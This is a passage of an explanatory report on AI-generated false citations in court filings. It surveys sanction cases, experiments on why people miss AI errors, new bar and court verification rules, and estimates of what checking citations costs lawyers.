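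*Leiske* gives more reason than *Mata* to worry about relying on human review, because Rollo knew the risk and assigned two people to the check, while the lawyers in *Mata* barely understood what ChatGPT was. But *Leiske* is a single case, and the public record contains nothing about briefs on which the firm's safeguards worked.

### When the judge's own order is wrong

Demir notes that the documented cases also include judges' own orders. In July 2025 Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix after the company's lawyers pointed out that it contained false quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. Neals told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for research and that the draft had gone out before his chambers' usual review.

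In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, a Georgia trial judge signed an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and neither the lawyer nor the judge caught the fake cases. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order after the wife appealed. If she had not, it would probably have stood.

### Errors that survive a warning

Other lawyers have also failed, like Rollo, to correct their errors. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had cited a made-up precedent, promised that it would not happen again, and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", according to a justice quoted in *Scientific American*. In a federal case in Nevada, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation corrected a brief that cited fake cases but put more fake cases in the new version, Masnick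 reports.

A New York lawyer in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* cited 23 fake cases, many of them after learning of the problem. According to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, he told the appeals court that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court still fined him $5,000 for the fake cases.

These cases are better evidence than the original errors that people can check their work and still miss mistakes, because each lawyer knew that a judge would read the next version closely. But they are also the most likely to end in a long, angry opinion, while a lawyer who corrects a brief properly attracts less attention. On the day of Renfer's hearing, another judge in the same North Carolina district let a federal public defender file a corrected document. The defender had missed hallucinated cases in her sentencing memorandum before filing it, but she caught them afterwards and reported them on her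 own initiative.

A lawyer's candor often affects the sanction more than the errors do. In *People v. Crabill* (2023), a Colorado lawyer discovered the false citations before his hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. The state's disciplinary judge suspended him for a year and a day, with all but 90 days on probation. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they first asked to correct the brief.

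Most penalties are much milder. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counts 116 that record a professional sanction and 158 that record a sum of money. The median sum is $3,000. The largest is about $110,000, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers had deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported, which the judge called a coverup.

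Sometimes the client suffers most from a lawyer's false citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), a trademark suit, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found three instances of false citations by the same lawyer. She entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a decision on the merits. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* quotes her conclusion that he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes".

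At the other extreme, the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence" after receiving a brief that a dissenting judge said had "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the dissenter wanted sanctions.

### Who finds the errors, and what nobody can count

Opponents pointed out the errors in *Mata*, *Fivehouse* and *Leiske*, and judges did in *Farris* and the Delaware federal case. The database does not record who found each error, so identifying a general pattern would require reading the rulings one by one.

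Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to check citations, but they do not always do so. According to a June 2026 *ABA Journal* headline reproduced by Currier, more courts are "coming down on 'non-offending counsel'", meaning lawyers who did not make the errors. Judges may miss the errors too. In *Fivehouse*, Numbers wrote that some judges lack the time and resources to verify every citation, and that not every client can pay a lawyer to examine each case the other side cites. He asked what would have happened if nobody had detected the fabrications.

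The missing errors are the main obstacle to using the record as a measure of human review. For lawyers, the number of rulings depends on four other quantities:

rulings = AI-assisted filings × share of drafts with errors × share of those that lawyers fail to fix × share of the remainder that someone catches and a judge writes about

The database counts rulings, but the number of false citations that lawyers fixed or missed is unknown, so it can't show how careful lawyers are. Suppose, using invented figures, that American lawyers prepared 100,000 filings with AI in the first nine months of 2026, and that 20% of the drafts contained a false citation. If the lawyers fixed 95% of those 20,000 drafts, 1,000 bad filings reached the courts, and the 361 entries in the database would mean that courts caught and ruled on 36% of them. If the lawyers fixed only half, 10,000 bad filings reached the courts,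 and the same 361 entries would represent 3.6%.

The last quantity could be very small. In a blog post reprinted as Libertarian Guide's *AI Hallucination Case Stemming from Use of a Paralegal’s AI-Based Research*, the law professor Eugene Volokh called the published decisions probably "just the tip of the iceberg". He argued that many judges who notice a false citation do not mention it in a decision, and that most American decisions come from state trial courts and never appear on Westlaw. Charlotin, who has read many of these rulings, told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". The cases that courts have identified are indeed few compared with the volume of litigation, but Volokh was describing cases that published decisions don't reveal, and the database cannot show how many of those there are.

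Some AI errors would rarely lead to a ruling even if someone noticed them, because they help the opponent, who then has good reason to stay quiet. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points that a client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

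## Why do trained readers miss errors in fluent legal prose?

The most likely reason is that trained readers often do not open the cited source. A sentence that misdescribes a real case can be clear, confident and correctly formatted, so readers can find the mistake only by checking the case. Experiments on students and the general public suggest that people leave more machine errors uncorrected when fixing them takes extra work, and that warnings and rewards only partly help. Many writers also argue that polished AI prose makes readers less careful, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on lawyers.

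### Not checking, and checking badly

Some readers never check a citation, as in *Mercante v. Tarzia*. Others check it but miss the problem, as Richard Rollo did when he corrected his brief in the Delaware fee dispute.

How many errors a reader catches depends on both steps:

share of errors caught = share of errors checked × share of those checks that succeed

Suppose a lawyer checks half the citations in a draft and spots 90% of the errors among them, catching 45% of all the errors. A lawyer who checks 90% of the citations but spots only half the errors among them catches the same share. The first lawyer needs more time or discipline, while the second needs to get better at comparing a claim with an opinion. Most studies examine only the finished document, which doesn't show whether the lawyer skipped a citation or checked it and missed the error.

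### What law students left in their work

The best experiment on legal users is *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomized trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026). In the fall of 2024, upper-level law students at Minnesota and Michigan completed six assignments of the kind a junior associate gets, including a persuasive letter, a non-disclosure agreement and the analysis of a complaint. The researchers split the students into three groups and rotated the tools, so that each student did two assignments with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI. Vincent AI searches a legal database before it answers, while OpenAI's o1-preview was a general reasoning model without one.

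The first version of the paper, from March 2025, had 127 participants. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, the company behind Vincent AI, quotes the paper's hallucination counts.

| Condition | Hallucinations in the finished work |
|---|---|
| Vincent AI | 3 |
| No AI | 4 |
| o1-preview | 11 |

If every student finished every assignment, each condition covered about 254 assignments, with about four hallucinations per 100 for o1-preview and between one and two for the other conditions. The press release says Vincent AI hallucinates even less than humans, but the difference is a single error. Even the gap between 11 hallucinations and 4 could be luck. If both conditions were equally prone to hallucinations and each hallucination were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time.

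The journal version's claim, that Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations", is weaker than the press release's. Clio, which now sells Vincent, puts the number of students in the journal version at 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, so the counts may have changed too.

These numbers don't measure how well the students caught errors. The raw answers could have contained 12 hallucinations or 200 before the students' work was left with 11, and the students could have missed those 11 by not checking or by checking badly. The counts may also be too low, because someone had to notice each hallucination in the students' work, and a subtly misdescribed case is easy to overlook. The trial's public registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), lists quality, time and productivity as outcomes but not hallucinations.

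In *Borderline Disaster* (2025), Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, studied students who had practiced checking AI output and received feedback on their attempts. They were taking his elective on law and emerging technologies, and their assignment was a policy submission on self-driving vehicles. They could use AI if they backed up its claims with credible sources. Of the 72 students in the class, 28 agreed to let him study their work.

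Several students still submitted false information. Alimardani writes in LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, that wholly invented sources were rare, and that more often a real source did not support the student's claim. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles "could remove up to 9 out of 10 cars in urban areas", but the source made that claim only about a mid-sized European city that combined shared "TaxiBots" with high-capacity public transport. Another wrote that Caterpillar's self-driving trucks had moved more than five billion tons of material in 2021–22. The source gave the tonnage but not the period.

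Alimardani overlooked several such errors when he first read the assignments. He found them only after spending several hours on each assignment, checking every claim against its source. He writes that he would probably have missed many of them without the study. He suspects that many other educators have missed similar errors, according to the University of Wollongong's *Why the use of GenAI in higher education is a cautionary tale*.

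His own experience is better evidence about the two failures than the students' work. He missed errors when he read for plausibility but found them when he opened the sources, so his problem was mainly that he hadn't checked. The students may have failed in either way. A student who opened the TaxiBots report and searched for "9 out of" would have found the phrase and might have stopped there.

The sources in this study were about vehicles, and the readers were students and one lecturer. A direct test for law would give practicing lawyers AI-written research with planted errors and count how many they find. No such experiment appears to have been published. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) sorts the studies of legal AI it surveyed into four kinds, none of which measures what lawyers catch: hallucinations in general models, errors in commercial tools, preferences between AI and human answers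 in teaching, and software that verifies citations.

In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), 75 lawyers and law students rated the correctness and language of documents labeled as human-written or AI-written. Such ratings can show whether lawyers are biased for or against AI, but not whether they would notice a misdescribed holding.

Outside law, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) shows how such a test could work. The researchers planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers, gave participants a search engine next to the chat, and logged their actions. They then looked for the false statements in the final submissions. Logs like these can help a researcher distinguish participants who never checked the answers from those who checked and were still misled.

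### Polish and correct format

Schwarcz and colleagues' trial shows why good writing is now a less reliable sign of good research. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that both AI tools made students' work clearer, better organized and more professional. Reviewers who knew which students had used AI also found fewer typos and smoother paragraphs in those students' work. But the evidence that the tools improved accuracy was mixed. The only clear gain came from o1-preview, on an assignment about a single document that the students had in front of them.

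A partner who treats typos and muddled paragraphs as signs of careless research gets less warning from a fluent draft. Many partners probably read this way, because rushed associates often used to produce both sloppy prose and sloppy research, but the trial does not show that they do.

A well-formed citation is an even weaker signal, because the format is the part of a citation that language models learn most easily. *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams* (Brown, 2025) describes a judge who found the authorities in a brief persuasive until he looked them up and discovered that some did not exist.

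Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had similar experiences with real cases. One who had read the cited cases said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools "produce text that sounds reasonable" but often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. The defender's example was a question about whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. A tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defense under certain conditions, when nothing in the case supports that.

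*From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026) tested models on Vietnamese law and found fluent, logical-sounding explanations that contained subtle errors of interpretation. It warns of an "illusion of competence" among lay users, but the study graded the models' output, so this effect on readers is the researchers' inference.

*Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* tested second-year economics and management students at a business school, who had to judge the accuracy of AI-generated answers in a high-stakes assessment. Only 20% identified the hallucinations. Because finding errors was the assignment, this is evidence that the students checked and failed, rather than that they didn't bother to check. Students with better grades and stronger interpretive skills did better, which suggests that knowing the subject helps. But the students had no badly written answers for comparison, so the result can't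 show how much the fluent prose contributed to the missed errors.

### Confident answers that are wrong

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Dahl and colleagues found that the models of 2023 were poor at predicting their own hallucinations, and Demir found GPT-6 Luna similarly overconfident. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and found that Meta AI gave wrong answers with high confidence 31.7% of the time, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules that had since been amended, yet it rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average.

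In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied whether confident errors mislead people, using seven reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always confidently and with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

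That 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide. If the wrong answers affected only people who opened the chat, which they did on 52.8% of those puzzles, the drop among them was about 27 percentage points:

(45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 ≈ 27

When people asked the tool for an answer and it gave a wrong one, they repeated it about 80 times out of 100. In about 27 of those 80 cases they would have been right on their own, which is still a lot of harm from a tool they were free to ignore.

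Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their own answers, from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Without feedback, they apparently did not notice how unreliable the chatbot was.

Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The term is somewhat stronger than the data support, because the experiment recorded people's answers, which don't show whether someone copied the chatbot or read its explanation carefully and found it convincing. Since the chatbot always sounded confident, the results also don't show whether a more hesitant one would have misled fewer people.

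### Deadlines, rewards and warnings

Lawyers who file false citations often blame lack of time. Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in a second experiment with 485 people, 228 of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer were no more likely to follow it with the time limit (72.3%) than without it (74.6%).

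Deadlines could still cause lawyers to miss errors, despite this result. A person can think about the bat-and-ball problem in a few seconds, but opening an opinion and finding the relevant passage takes minutes, and a lawyer with a filing due that evening may skip it. The experiment is better evidence about people's judgment under pressure than about whether they look up sources.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether motivation helps. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither money nor feedback.

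| | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when the chatbot was right | Correct when it was wrong | Rejected its wrong answer after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Cash and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

Cash and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, but people still accepted most of them. The group with rewards also did much better without the chatbot, so part of the improvement came from thinking harder about the puzzles. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered this group's scores by about 19 percentage points compared with working alone, and the other group's by about 12. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that motivation made people less vulnerable relative to their own ability.

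Lawyers have much more at stake than 20 cents, but they rarely get this kind of feedback. A lawyer who files a brief that misdescribes a case finds out only if an opponent or a judge notices. The experiment combined cash with feedback, so it can't show how well a strong incentive works with no feedback, which is closer to a lawyer's situation.

Courts and law firms have relied heavily on warnings. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The students then used it for both tasks. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify its summaries. The math warning had no significant effect, and few students checked the chatbot's answers to the math problems. Some said they trusted AI with math, and others said the time limit,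 set to imitate a real deadline, had cut into their checking.

This study measured whether students verified the output, so it is direct evidence about failures to check. The result is mildly encouraging for law, because the warning worked on the task of describing what a source says. But the experiment ended soon after the warning, so it is weak evidence about a lawyer who heard the same warning at a training session last year. Alimardani's students had instruction, practice and feedback over several sessions, and some still got their sources wrong.

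Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and those who viewed AI favorably also made fewer corrections. The report treats this as an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Some participants may have noticed an error but left it to avoid the extra work, so the result does not necessarily mean that they believed the wrong suggestions.

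Legal research tools create a similar imbalance, since accepting a paragraph takes at most one click, while rejecting it means reading an opinion and perhaps starting the search again. In Schwarcz and colleagues' trial, both tools shortened five of the six assignments, Vincent AI by 14% to 37% and o1-preview by 12% to 28%. Students may have saved some of that time by skipping checks, but the trial recorded only the total minutes they reported.

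Laziness cannot be the whole explanation. Scientific American also reports experiments in which people classified images as showing civilians or enemy combatants, then decided whether to fire a missile. A robot gave random feedback on each classification. Participants' first judgments were mostly right, but participants reversed most of the judgments that the robot disputed. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, said participants "were really trying". But they had no independent record to consult, whereas a lawyer who doubts an AI's account of a case can read the case.

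### When most of the answer is true

Occasional false citations are harder to catch than frequent ones. At the 6.57% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, a lawyer who looks up five citations will find no errors about 71% of the time (0.9343^5), if errors are independent. Those five results are almost no evidence that the sixth citation is correct, even though trusting the rest after checking five feels reasonable.

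A sentence can also contain both true and false statements, as in the Caterpillar example. A reader who confirms the striking figure of five billion tons may feel that the check is done and never look at the date. Similarly, people who check a legal citation can miss an error if they check only the most noticeable part.

Alimardani thinks that the mixture changes how people behave as they work, and he coined the term "verification drift" for this change. Users start out cautious because they know AI makes things up, but the authoritative tone and many accurate details gradually make the output seem reliable, until checking no longer feels necessary. He offers this as one possible explanation for his students' errors. His study can't confirm it, because a finished assignment doesn't show whether the student ever checked the output or when they stopped. To test the explanation, a researcher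 would have to record how often the same people open sources early and late in their work.

A survey of Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* gives some indirect evidence that people become careless when they don't run into errors. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never seen one. That experience may have made them more careful, but they may also have found more fabrications because they checked more. In the same study, 81.6% of students knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court can lead to contempt proceedings, so ignorance of the consequences does not explain much of the difference.

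Trust in an AI can also persist because users don't check its answers. The psychologist Sophie Nightingale told Scientific American that users who assume an AI is correct "don't ever get to the ground truth", so they have no reason to question it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. A lawyer who first tries a research tool on familiar, settled questions may therefore trust it too much on obscure ones.

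### Delegation

In several of the court cases, including those of Rollo and Steven Howe, more than one person could have caught the error. Brown describes another case in which lawyers at K&L Gates, a large international firm, had not checked a draft from another firm on the same side.

A second reader helps only if they check the brief themselves. If two people would each catch 70% of the errors and they check independently, 9% of the errors survive (0.3 × 0.3). If the second person relies on the first instead of checking, 30% survive, even though two people have approved the brief. No experiment has measured how often this happens with AI-assisted legal work, so the evidence that delegation causes missed errors comes from a handful of cases that ended badly.

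Law firm leaders worry more about AI's effect on junior lawyers' judgment. IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI* covers a report in which the consultancy Positive Group says that dependence on AI is impairing professional judgment, especially among juniors who use it for routine work. The report draws on interviews with 16 senior leaders at commercial firms. Their opinions are useful, but they can't establish that anyone's judgment has declined. Positive Group also advises firms on behavior, so it has an interest in finding this problem.

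A more recent trial provides evidence against a general loss of legal skill, at least over the length of an experiment. According to Midwest Frontier AI, Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota published the trial, which involved about 100 second- and third-year law students, in April 2026. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI in the early stages did not reduce the students' later understanding of the legal principles. Schwarcz said that AI had helped them understand the governing law better. However, students who understand a doctrine well may still not open the case cited for it.

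### A trusted name

Lawyers have used Westlaw and Lexis to look up the law for decades, and the vendors use that reputation to sell their AI tools. Magesh and colleagues quote a LexisNexis statement that its AI's answers are based on authoritative resources "that can be relied upon with confidence". A lawyer who would never trust ChatGPT with a citation might believe that claim. Howe used a Westlaw product in *Farris*, but the case does not show that the Westlaw name made him less careful.

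General research makes such an effect plausible. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments combined, people who trusted AI more were more vulnerable to its wrong answers. Nightingale's team had people classify images with guidance that was right only half the time. Some participants believed the guidance came from an AI, and others believed it came from humans. When people thought it came from an AI, those with positive attitudes toward AI did worse than those with less favorable views. Attitudes toward AI made no such difference when people thought the guidance came from humans.

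Both results concern attitudes toward AI in general, and neither study assigned those attitudes at random. A researcher could isolate the brand's effect by showing lawyers the same flawed answer under a Westlaw label and a ChatGPT label, and recording how many of them open the cited cases. The public defenders named Westlaw and Lexis as tools whose citations they had found inadequate, which suggests that the label does not stop everyone from noticing errors.

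### Are lawyers different, and is fluency to blame?

Most people in these experiments had no professional stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters a great deal. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who earn more by working quickly and often knew nothing about the subject, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had experts doing work that resembled their own. Three other studies of experts in realistic conditions did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker.

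This is the best reason to doubt that practicing lawyers would defer to AI as readily as the people solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but it doesn't show that they are immune. Expertise helps most when the evidence is in front of the expert, as it is for a doctor looking at a scan. A lawyer who reads that the Supreme Court ruled for the borrower in *Robers* may find that legally plausible, and would have to check the opinion to learn that the borrower lost. Experts can struggle even with the source open. In the 2024 audit, two trained graders disagreed on about one answer in seven.

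None of these experiments tested whether fluency itself causes readers to miss errors, which would require showing the same false statement in polished prose to some readers and in clumsy prose to others. They varied the correctness of the AI's answers, the time limit, the rewards, the warnings and the effort of making a correction. The evidence that effort matters, and that a combination of rewards and feedback does, therefore comes from randomized comparisons, though not with lawyers. The evidence for habit comes from Alimardani's interpretation and a survey, and the evidence for fluency comes from interviews, individual anecdotes and the observation that AI improves the writing more reliably than the accuracy.

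Fluency also doesn't explain why readers can't detect a misstated holding from the text alone. If an AI described *Robers* backwards in clumsy, misspelled sentences, a reader who didn't know the case would still have to open it to discover the error. Fluent prose could do harm earlier, when a lawyer with eleven citations and an hour left decides which cases to open, because a clumsy paragraph would give the lawyer a reason to check its citations first.

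## What must lawyers check, and what does checking cost?

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for every citation in it, whatever tool produced them. A full check means opening each source, comparing it with the claim it is cited for, and confirming that it is still good law. No published study appears to have timed lawyers doing this, so any estimate of how long it takes depends on assumptions. Under plausible assumptions, checking a brief full of citations can use up most of the time that AI saves or only a small part of it, depending mainly on how much of that reading the lawyer would have done anyway. When lawyers skip the check, their opponents and the court have to do it.

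### What the existing rules require

The main rule in federal civil cases is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the text published by Justia, a legal information site, a lawyer or unrepresented party who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, among other things. The rule does not mention citations, but courts treat a failure to check them as a breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of *Mata*, in which the judge relied on both Rule 11 and the court's inherent power.

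Lawyers also have professional duties, and breaching them can lead to discipline even if no judge imposes a sanction. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and states adopt their own versions. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes keeping up with relevant technology. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that lawyers should not use a tool without knowing how it can contribute to errors, even if it comes from a trusted legal vendor.

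Rule 3.3, which covers candor, prohibits lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court and requires them to correct any material one they have already made. A lawyer who misses a fake case has therefore not necessarily broken this rule, but one who discovers the error and leaves it in the brief has. The rule also requires lawyers to disclose controlling precedent that directly contradicts their client's position if the other side has not, and checking the citations in a draft will not reveal that such a case is missing.

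A paralegal may look up the cases, but Rule 5.3 makes lawyers responsible for supervising assistants who are not lawyers. Howe failed to do this in *Farris*.

In July 2024 the ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The amount of review depends on the tool and the task, but lawyers must review the output, including its citations, and correct any errors before filing anything in court. The opinion also says that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's past experience justifies relying on it. Mississippi's ethics opinion copies this sentence, and a National Law Review article about that opinion calls the guidance wrong.

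That criticism is justified for citations. Legal tools did badly in the 2024 audit, and a lawyer who has not opened the sources cannot know whether past answers were reliable. But the example in the sentence is generating ideas, and lighter review does little harm there because the lawyer still has to find authority for any idea worth using.

*From Process to Evidence* lists what a lawyer can do when checking is expensive:

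- decline the task
- work without the tool
- use the tool only for parts of the task where its reliability is known and the lawyer can check the output
- check everything, even if that means redoing the work
- check what is practical, accept the remaining risk and certify the result

It argues that the duties permit all five, though some may leave the lawyer liable for errors. The fifth is hard to reconcile with *Farris*, in which the court told lawyers to check the accuracy of every citation they present. It makes more sense for a 2,000-document review than for a brief.

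According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the Advocates Act of 1961 and the Bar Council's rules do not mention AI but impose the same duties on Indian lawyers. The Kerala High Court has set stricter limits for judges. Its July 2025 policy bars the state's district judiciary from using generative AI for legal reasoning or decisions, but allows translation and administrative uses if someone verifies the output.

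### New rules in California, Texas and elsewhere

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the state's rules of conduct. The bar proposed amending six rules. The first draft would have required lawyers to verify every AI output, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026).

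The bar revised the package after public comments closed in May 2026. Under the second version, described in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers would instead use professional judgment about what they put into a tool and what comes out. They would still have to verify any authority they cite to a client or another party. Before citing authority to a court, they would have to make sure none of it is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

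Comments on that version closed on August 6, 2026, but the amendments are not yet final. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists them for another round of comment, open until January 12, 2027.

On June 26, 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval to a new Rule 13 in *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026). Under the rule, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, would represent that they had verified its accuracy, including that the "citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated".

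The Texas draft's promise about citations appears stricter than Rule 11. Signers promise that a filing is not groundless only as far as they know after reasonable inquiry, but their promise about citations has no such limit. A lawyer who checked carefully and missed one invented quotation could therefore break the rule, although judges would have to presume good faith and keep any sanction proportionate. An official note says the rule does not govern disputes over how to interpret a case. Reporting that a court reversed a decision it actually upheld would probably count as fabrication, but overstating a holding might not.

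The Supreme Court of Texas expected the rule to take effect on October 1. Its list of orders showed no final approval as of September 22, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October.

Other courts have already adopted rules. In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit adopted one requiring human review of all filings that use AI, which *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) calls unprecedented. Florida's Supreme Court issued a rule on hallucinations in filings, according to a June report, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (Rabb, 2026). Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and people representing themselves to verify AI-generated citations and evidence independently, and threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*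 (Law360).

New York is more permissive. Since June 1, 2026, it has let lawyers use AI in court submissions without disclosing it, NYSBA reports. Each judge can adopt a model rule that requires lawyers to review a submission carefully and ensure that it contains no fabricated material.

These rules mostly repeat what Rule 11 and the duty of candor already required of lawyers, and they don't make citations any quicker to check. They may be more useful to people without lawyers, who are less likely to know about those duties.

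### One citation, step by step

A full check of a case citation has six steps.

1. Enter the reporter citation in a database and see whether a case comes up.
2. Compare the name, court and year.
3. Open the opinion at the pincite and compare any quotation word for word.
4. Read enough of the opinion to establish what the court decided, and make sure that the cited passage is not a losing argument, a dissent or a summary of the ruling under appeal.
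5. Run the case through a citator and read any later decision that may have changed the law on this point.
6. Decide whether the case binds the court that will read the brief, and whether its facts are close enough to the client's.

With a paid database, the first two steps probably take about a minute if the case exists. If nothing comes up, the lawyer has to rule out a typing error or a gap in the database and then find a replacement. Steps 3 to 5 take longer because they require reading.

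None of the available figures measure how long it takes to check a citation. Lawyers in the Vals AI study averaged about 23 minutes to research and write an answer to a question, so ten minutes seems a reasonable guess for one full check. At that pace, checking 30 citations would take five hours, while confirming only that they exist might take half an hour. A lawyer who cites the same opinion several times needs to read it only once, but an unfamiliar 60-page opinion could take much longer than ten minutes.

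The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks.

### Thirty citations

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole brief. Take the lowest and the latest rates of fabricated or mismatched citations that Liu and colleagues measured for ChatGPT models. If errors are independent, the chance that a draft with 30 citations contains at least one is:

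at 1.23% per citation: 1 − 0.9877^30 ≈ 31%

at 6.57% per citation: 1 − 0.9343^30 ≈ 87%

Suppose the lawyer checks the draft and catches nine out of ten errors. The higher rate falls to 0.657% per citation, and the chance that at least one error survives is:

1 − 0.99343^30 ≈ 18%

A lawyer who catches 90% of the errors would still file a bad citation in nearly one brief in five. To get that risk below 5%, the lawyer would have to catch more than 97% of the errors.

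Errors probably cluster, because a tool that is weak in one area of law is likely to get several citations in that area wrong. According to NYSBA, the lawyer in *Flycatcher* defended himself by saying that "only" 14 of his 60 cases were hallucinated. At 6.57%, the expected number would be about four. That brief is an extreme example, since it led to sanctions, and a different tool may have produced it. But if errors do cluster, fewer drafts contain them than the calculation suggests, and the drafts that do contain more. Clustering helps a careful lawyer, who can treat one fake case as a reason to recheck everything else.

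### Does checking cancel the gain?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that the need to check AI output often makes its net value to lawyers negligible. He reasons that AI models cannot tell whether a statement is true and that users cannot see how the models reached it. Because lawyers owe the court honesty, they have to verify the output by hand, so he concludes that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify. In a passage quoted by Above the Law, he describes AI's net value to legal practice as "grossly overestimated".

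He presents this as a hypothesis. Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, explains that as people trust AI more, its mistakes cost clients more, so verification becomes more important. But that does not establish that the extra checking takes as long as the AI saves. A simple account of the net value keeps the two apart:

net value = time saved − (checking time per citation × number of citations) − expected loss from surviving errors

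The student trial by Schwarcz and colleagues gives a rough range for the first term, the time AI saves. Vincent AI cut the time students spent on five of the six assignments by 14% to 37%. The same percentages would save 2.8 to 7.4 hours on a brief that would take 20 hours without AI.

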